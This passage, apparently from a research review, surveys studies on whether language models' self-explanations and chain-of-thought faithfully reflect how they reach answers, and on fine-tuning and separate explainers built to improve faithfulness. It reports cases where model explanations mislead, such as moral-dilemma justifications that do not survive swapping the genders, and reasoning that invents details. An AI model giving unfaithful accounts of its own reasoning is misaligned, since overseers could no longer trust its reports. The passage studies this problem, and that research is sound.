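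| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the advantage is small, because another model's explanation produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from information that any capable model could supply.

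The rest of an explanation can still matter in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's focused on low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a new record with more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly when they saw its own explanation and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

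This doesn't necessarily require introspection. A model that always gives great weight to time at the company may mention it whenever it explains why employees leave, even when explaining another model's answer. The explanation would then reflect a shared habit, not how the model reached this particular answer.

Explanations also reduced the observers' bias towards expecting any change in the record to change the answer. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. The two observers that were best without explanations gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 to 12. The first two also gained less as a share of their possible improvement, about a quarter compared with a third for the others. The value of an explanation therefore depends on who reads it, and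 these figures don't show how much people would gain.

Some errors are unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, more than twice the measured 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has other causes.

### Sentences help more than words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on the same test. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attributions came from altering the input and observing the effect. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, across the three models.

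| Explanation | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Neither attributions nor self-explanations were more helpful overall. A sentence from an attribution helped more than an explanation written after the answer, but less than step-by-step reasoning. Single words were almost useless, although most of the plausibility studies score lists of words.

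Much of the reasoning's value again came from information about the task rather than about Llama 3. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points to GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama 3 and an average of 18.2 to its predictions of the other two models. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the next question was when that office was founded. Any model that noticed the omission would probably decline to answer.

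By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3's short explanations were more informative than its reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the observers may have missed the relevant part of the reasoning. The new questions also changed a patient's features instead of asking for another fact from the same passage, so the reasoning could reveal less about the answers.

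### When explanations mislead

Extra information sometimes makes predictions worse. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that a model would name El Temür as the suspected killer of Tugh Temür. The model's reasoning included the claim that El Temür had supposedly poisoned someone else. Given this reasoning, GPT-5-mini wrongly predicted that the model would give no answer.

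Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 12.9% for the smallest Gemma and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the other eight models they list. Some observers would have been wrong without the explanation, so these rates don't measure how often explanations caused wrong predictions.

Moral dilemmas produced the clearest failures. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

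Average NSG was 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes records. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have done much better without its explanations. NSG was also low on a test of social stereotypes, at 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

In the income records, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but about equally common whether or not race, sex or age changed. These results don't support the conclusion that models hide their biases. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features relevant to the task.

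Unexpected causes are a harder test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

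A plausible explanation of that mistake would probably mention arithmetic, not parameter names. In reasoning models, Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. They selected for surprising behaviour, so the results don't show how often explanations fail on ordinary questions. Mayne and colleagues' records are closer to a case where causes are easy to predict, because each record lists a few features, most of which plausibly matter.

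### Which conditions have researchers tested?

Mayne and colleagues varied how far the new record could differ from the original and found that Qwen 3 32B's explanations became less informative as the permitted difference grew. An explanation is therefore a better guide to the model's behaviour on similar cases than to its behaviour in general.

They also asked each model how confident it was. For all the proprietary models, explanations of high-confidence answers were more informative than those of medium-confidence answers. With Claude Opus 4.5, for example, observers gained 16.8 points when its confidence was high, 8.9 when it was medium and 2.9 when it was low. The smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

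Mayne and colleagues also tested the effect of general training directly, though in only one model family, by measuring Olmo 3 models at successive stages of development. NSG stayed flat or fell during the base-model stages, then generally rose during later training, reaching 34.3% in the final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The exception was training on ordinary instructions after reasoning examples, which lowered NSG.

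The role of distinctive vocabulary is an inference from comparisons between tasks. None of these studies kept the task fixed and varied only the length of the text or the distinctiveness of its evidence. The idea that explanations work better for expected causes than for unexpected ones is also an inference, since the supporting studies used different tasks and measures.

It is also unclear whether a model must be accurate for its explanations to be informative. Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with accuracy, but the models Mayne and colleagues tested were correct only 57% of the time when their confidence was high, and their explanations still added 12 points to observers' accuracy. Observers may need a model that applies the same criteria from one case to the next, even if those criteria are wrong. Comparing models that are equally accurate but differ in consistency on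 near-identical records could test this.

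## If a model is fine-tuned, should it learn the answers or the explanations?

In the most direct comparison, training on correct answers made two chat models much more accurate but rarely made their explanations more faithful. Training on explanations of the models' own predictions usually made the explanations more faithful, although some of the models became worse at the task.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka ran this comparison in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-tuned model built on Llama 2. They trained some copies on the correct labels for a task and others to explain whatever label the model had predicted, right or wrong. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, natural language inference (SNLI), and sorting news headlines by topic (AGNews).

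### Building explanations to learn from

Nobody has a collection of explanations known to be faithful, so Doi and colleagues built approximate ones by testing the model on every word. They replaced a word w with a redaction marker and measured how far the probability of the predicted label ŷ fell:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w redacted)

The word with the largest fall became the explanation. For example, if the model calls "I hate waking up early" negative, that word might be "hate". The researchers then wrote the explanation in one of three styles: the word itself, the sentence with that word redacted, or an edited sentence meant to reverse the prediction, such as "I love waking up early". Tulu-2 supplied the replacement words.

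The researchers trained each explanation-trained copy on 50,000 examples of one style on one task. They mixed in 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original instruction tuning to preserve its other skills. Fayyaz and colleagues had trained Llama-3 on labelled examples alone, and its word lists got much worse.

The test of faithfulness is Madsen and colleagues' self-consistency check, and the score is the share of predictions that change when the researchers edit the text as the explanation indicates. These are the scores for one-word lists:

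| Model and task | No further training | Trained on labels | Trained on explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, tweets | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.300 |
| 7B, SNLI | 0.199 | 0.161 | 0.457 |
| 7B, headlines | 0.248 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| 13B, tweets | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.255 |
| 13B, SNLI | 0.177 | 0.182 | 0.299 |
| 13B, headlines | 0.185 | 0.099 | 0.281 |

Training on explanations raised the score in 15 of 18 cases across all three styles. The exceptions were the 7B model's word lists for headlines and the 13B model's redactions and edits on SNLI. Training on labels lowered the score in 12 of the 18 cases, including all six that involved headlines.

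Label training, however, produced more accurate models than explanation training. It raised the 7B model's accuracy on headlines from 0.750 to 0.904, while the three explanation-trained versions scored between 0.532 and 0.743, depending on the style they had learned. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest score. On tweets, most of the explanation-trained models became more accurate, though less so than the label-trained ones.

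### How high could the score go?

Many predictions don't depend on any single word, so a score of 0.300 is better than it looks. The explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed for the 7B model flipped only 34.2% of its predictions on a sample of 1,000 tweets.

That figure is also the highest that any choice of one word could achieve on those tweets. With only two sentiment labels, a prediction flips when the probability of the original label falls below one half. The constructed explanation names the word whose removal lowers that probability most, so if redacting it doesn't flip the prediction, redacting any other single word won't either. The untrained model's own choices flipped 12.4% of predictions on the same sample, about a third of the maximum. After training, its score of 0.300 on new tweets was close to that maximum.

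However, Doi and colleagues report the limit only for the original models, and training can change it. Training on labels can make a model's predictions harder to flip without making its explanations worse, as with the biographies in Fayyaz and colleagues' experiment. Training that makes a classifier less certain could make its predictions easier to flip. Repeating the word-by-word search on each trained model would show how much of the gap between training on labels and training on explanations comes from the explanations themselves.

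A related weakness is that the constructed explanations describe the model as it was before training, but training changes the weights used to classify the text as well as those used to explain it. The trained model could therefore give explanations that are accurate only for the earlier model. To get both accuracy and faithful explanations, it might be better to train on labels first, then construct explanations from the label-trained model's predictions. The experiment didn't test this.

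### Does the skill transfer?

If a model had learned only which word to name for one kind of prompt, its explanations should not improve for other kinds. Doi and colleagues tested for transfer in three ways.

Training raised the score from 0.216 to 0.451 for the 7B model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B model when they could list as many words as they liked for a tweet, although both had trained on single words. Longer lists flip more predictions, so the researchers also compared lists of the same length, and the trained models still did better. Training did not consistently improve redactions or edits.

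Training the 13B model to name words in tweets raised its score by 0.115 on tweets, but only by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on headlines. The words it named changed with the task, from "hate" and "can't" in tweets to "Iraq" and "Google" in headlines, so the model hadn't simply memorised a list of emotional words. Redaction and editing did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

Doi and colleagues also report consistent transfer between styles, but some of the evidence is weak. They discarded any explanation that broke the instructions, for example by redacting two words. Out of about 5,000 tweets, the 13B model produced 1,291 usable redactions before fine-tuning and 175 after fine-tuning on word lists. Those 175 may have been more faithful, but the model had become much worse at writing usable redactions. Edits are better evidence, since each version produced about 1,070 usable ones.

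The same filter affects the main results. The untrained 7B model wrote only 886 usable redactions of tweets, and 10.2% of them flipped the prediction. After training on redactions, it wrote 4,706 usable ones, and 27.1% flipped the prediction. If unusable answers count as failures, the rates are about 2% and 26%, so much of the practical gain came from the model following the format more often. Word lists don't have this problem, because over 4,200 were usable in every case.

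### The targets resemble the test

Doi and colleagues redacted words both to choose each training target and to test the models. The training therefore rewards almost exactly what the test measures, and the models could improve for reasons specific to the redaction marker. If replacing a word with the marker confuses the model, that word will look important in both training and testing.

The edits partly address this objection. A model fine-tuned only on word lists also got better at editing tweets to reverse its predictions, and an ordinary edited sentence contains no marker. But the replaced word may be the same one that would have been redacted, so the two tests aren't fully independent. Inserting new words, as Siegel and colleagues did, would be a stricter check.

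Doi and colleagues don't test whether explanations help people predict the model's outputs, a property called simulatability, and leave this to future work. A person who learns that "not" was the most influential word in a tweet may still be unable to predict how the model will classify the next tweet.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Constructing a target is harder for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer. Researchers can test a single word by redacting it, but each reasoning step affects the later steps as well as the conclusion.

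Training on answers alone gives the reasoning no direct guidance. Lobo and colleagues saw a loss of faithfulness in Llama-3-8B after such training, but not in GPT-4. The loss recurred when they set the inner dimension of the trained matrices to 8, 16 and 32. All three models in the study were less accurate at step-by-step school mathematics after fine-tuning, including the versions trained on worked solutions to such problems.

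One exam question shows how far the reasoning could deteriorate after fine-tuning. The model had to diagnose a contact lens wearer with a painful eye. The fine-tuned Llama-3 repeated "This is a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately" in step after step. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote a more sensible argument, but it wasn't faithful either. It described an ulcer in a photograph that a text-only model couldn't have seen, argued for herpes simplex, and then answered herpes zoster. Fluent reasoning before fine-tuning is therefore a poor baseline for judging what fine-tuning damaged.

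Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train for faithful reasoning directly. They had a model write its reasoning for each training question, scored how faithful it was, and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring examples. The score comes from cutting the reasoning short. If p(k) is the probability of the model's final answer after it has read a fraction k of the reasoning, then

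faithfulness = 1 − ∫₀¹ p(k) dk

A model that is 90% sure of its answer throughout scores 0.1, and one whose confidence climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 0.5. Each cell below gives accuracy, then faithfulness.

| Model and task | No further training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on its most faithful reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, algebra | 0.43, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.68 | 0.43, 0.63 |
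| Llama-3-8B, logic | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.65 | 0.45, 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B, common falsehoods | 0.56, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.23 | 0.55, 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5, algebra | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.58, 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5, logic | 0.47, 0.40 | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5, common falsehoods | 0.64, 0.30 | 0.83, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.32 |

The gains from faithful reasoning were small and depended on the task. Ley and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing the training examples and made 48 comparisons with the original models. Ten showed a significant improvement at the 5% level, but six of those were for GPT-3.5 on the logic questions.

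They also report that training for faithfulness reduced accuracy by about 20% on the questions about common falsehoods. The table suggests a milder reading, because Llama-3's accuracy hardly changed from its untrained level of 0.56. The 20-point gap is with the version trained on correct answers, so the model mainly missed out on accuracy it could have gained from the same amount of training on answers.

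The most surprising result is Llama-3's rise from 0.41 to 0.65 on logic after training on answers alone, since Lobo and colleagues usually found the opposite. The tasks differ, but the measure may also be at fault. The margin of error shrank from 0.03 to 0.01, so the tuned model's scores must have been similar across questions. That could happen if the model gave its answer little probability until the last step, whatever the earlier steps contained, in which case the score would reflect how late the answer became likely.

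The measure can also be too harsh. On questions about common falsehoods, GPT-4 scored 0.04 for faithfulness. It answered 90% of them correctly, and did just as well without writing any reasoning. But reasoning the model didn't need could still accurately explain why the answer is right.

Ley and colleagues had little more success putting worked examples in the prompt or directly changing the model's internal states, and they conclude that current methods aren't enough. Research has continued, for instance in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

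### Learning from explanations that others wrote

Training material is easier to get from existing datasets than from a model's own behaviour. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models to write a label and a free-text explanation together, then tested them on 19 datasets they hadn't been trained on. These covered inference, fact-checking and the detection of false statements in summaries.

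The training examples came from e-SNLI, where people wrote the explanations, or from e-FEVER, where GPT-3 wrote them. The two models were T5-Large, whose original training had already included several inference datasets, and OLMo-7B, a base model. The researchers used 1 to 128 examples per label, or the whole dataset.

Three people rated each of 1,560 explanations on whether it justified the correct label. "Yes" counts as 1, "weakly yes" as 2/3, "weakly no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. A model trained to predict such judgements provided an Acceptability score for all 19 datasets.

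| Model and training source | Examples per label | Human rating | Acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, e-SNLI | 64 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| T5, e-SNLI | all | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| OLMo, e-FEVER | 16 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| OLMo, e-FEVER | 128 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| OLMo, e-FEVER | all | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| OLMo, e-SNLI | 128 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| OLMo, e-SNLI | all | 0.41 | 0.11 |

A few dozen examples per label were therefore enough to produce explanations that people rated, on average, close to "weakly yes". OLMo needed more examples to predict labels well, and its label scores were still improving at 128. With only one or two examples, it failed to learn the task. Training on all of e-SNLI gave OLMo the worst explanations of any model that people rated. Yang and colleagues suspect that this training made the model lose general skills.

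They also found that models with better label predictions tended to have higher Acceptability scores. This is partly because the score is based on the correct label, so a coherent explanation of a wrong prediction will still score badly. The human ratings avoid this problem because they cover only correct predictions.

Neither measure tests faithfulness. A model trained on e-SNLI learns how people justify a label, and one trained on e-FEVER learns how GPT-3 justifies one. Either model would give the same explanation even if it had reached its label by noticing the word "sleeping". The experiment also did not test an instruction-tuned model without this training, so it shows how little data is enough but not whether a chat model needs any.

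### Leaving the model alone

Training a separate explainer avoids any risk to the original model's accuracy. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains one, ExpNet, for BERT classifiers that have already learned their tasks. ExpNet uses the attention weights in BERT's last layer to predict which words a person would mark as the reason for the label.

For each word, ExpNet receives 24 numbers. Twelve are the attention weights from the marker at the start of the text to the word, one for each attention head, and twelve are the weights from the word to the marker. ExpNet passes these through a hidden layer of 16 units and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A word counts as important if its score is above 0.5. The network has only 417 trainable parameters.

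Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on a third. These are its F1 scores against human rationales:

| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Best of 12 standard methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet came first on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it. It can mark any number of words in each text, whereas the standard attribution methods had to mark a fixed number per dataset. On grammar, all twelve standard methods did worse than random marking, which suggests that the fixed number suited them badly. A measure based only on the ranking of words removes this advantage. By that measure, ExpNet was best on sentiment, but some gradient-based methods were slightly better on the other two tasks.

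ExpNet's inputs come from the classifier, so a classifier with different attention can receive a different explanation. But ExpNet is trained only to mark the words that annotators marked, so it may describe their judgments rather than the classifier's. For example, the classifier discussed earlier recognised texts about atheism by header words such as "Posting". If its attention focused on "Posting", this training would push ExpNet to treat that pattern as noise.

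Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, which leaves out many of the cases where a model's reasons and a person's are likely to differ. He accepts that the outputs are "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns", and he prefers agreement with people to masking tests because masks create unnatural text. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training rationales for sentiment and grammar, so the version tested on hate speech learned entirely from another model's choices.

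To help settle the question, one could give ExpNet the attention weights of a BERT that had never learned the task. If ExpNet's explanations still matched human rationales nearly as well, they would depend little on what the classifier had learned.

A separate explainer can learn from the model's behaviour instead. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the end, such as "Hint: A", and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the hint would change the original's answer, leaving the original as it was.

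Before this training, Qwen3-8B correctly described the effect of removing the hint in 8.9% of cases. It predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had balanced the questions so that about half of the answers did change. The trained copy was correct in 83.4% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, was correct in 58.1%.

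Li and colleagues take the difference as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler explanation is that the copy can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Either way, the training target was the model's actual behavior, so an explainer that learned to give only reasons people find sensible would have scored badly. The method is limited to influences that somebody has decided in advance to test, so an explainer trained on hints hasn't learned to report a misleading header word that nobody thought to remove.
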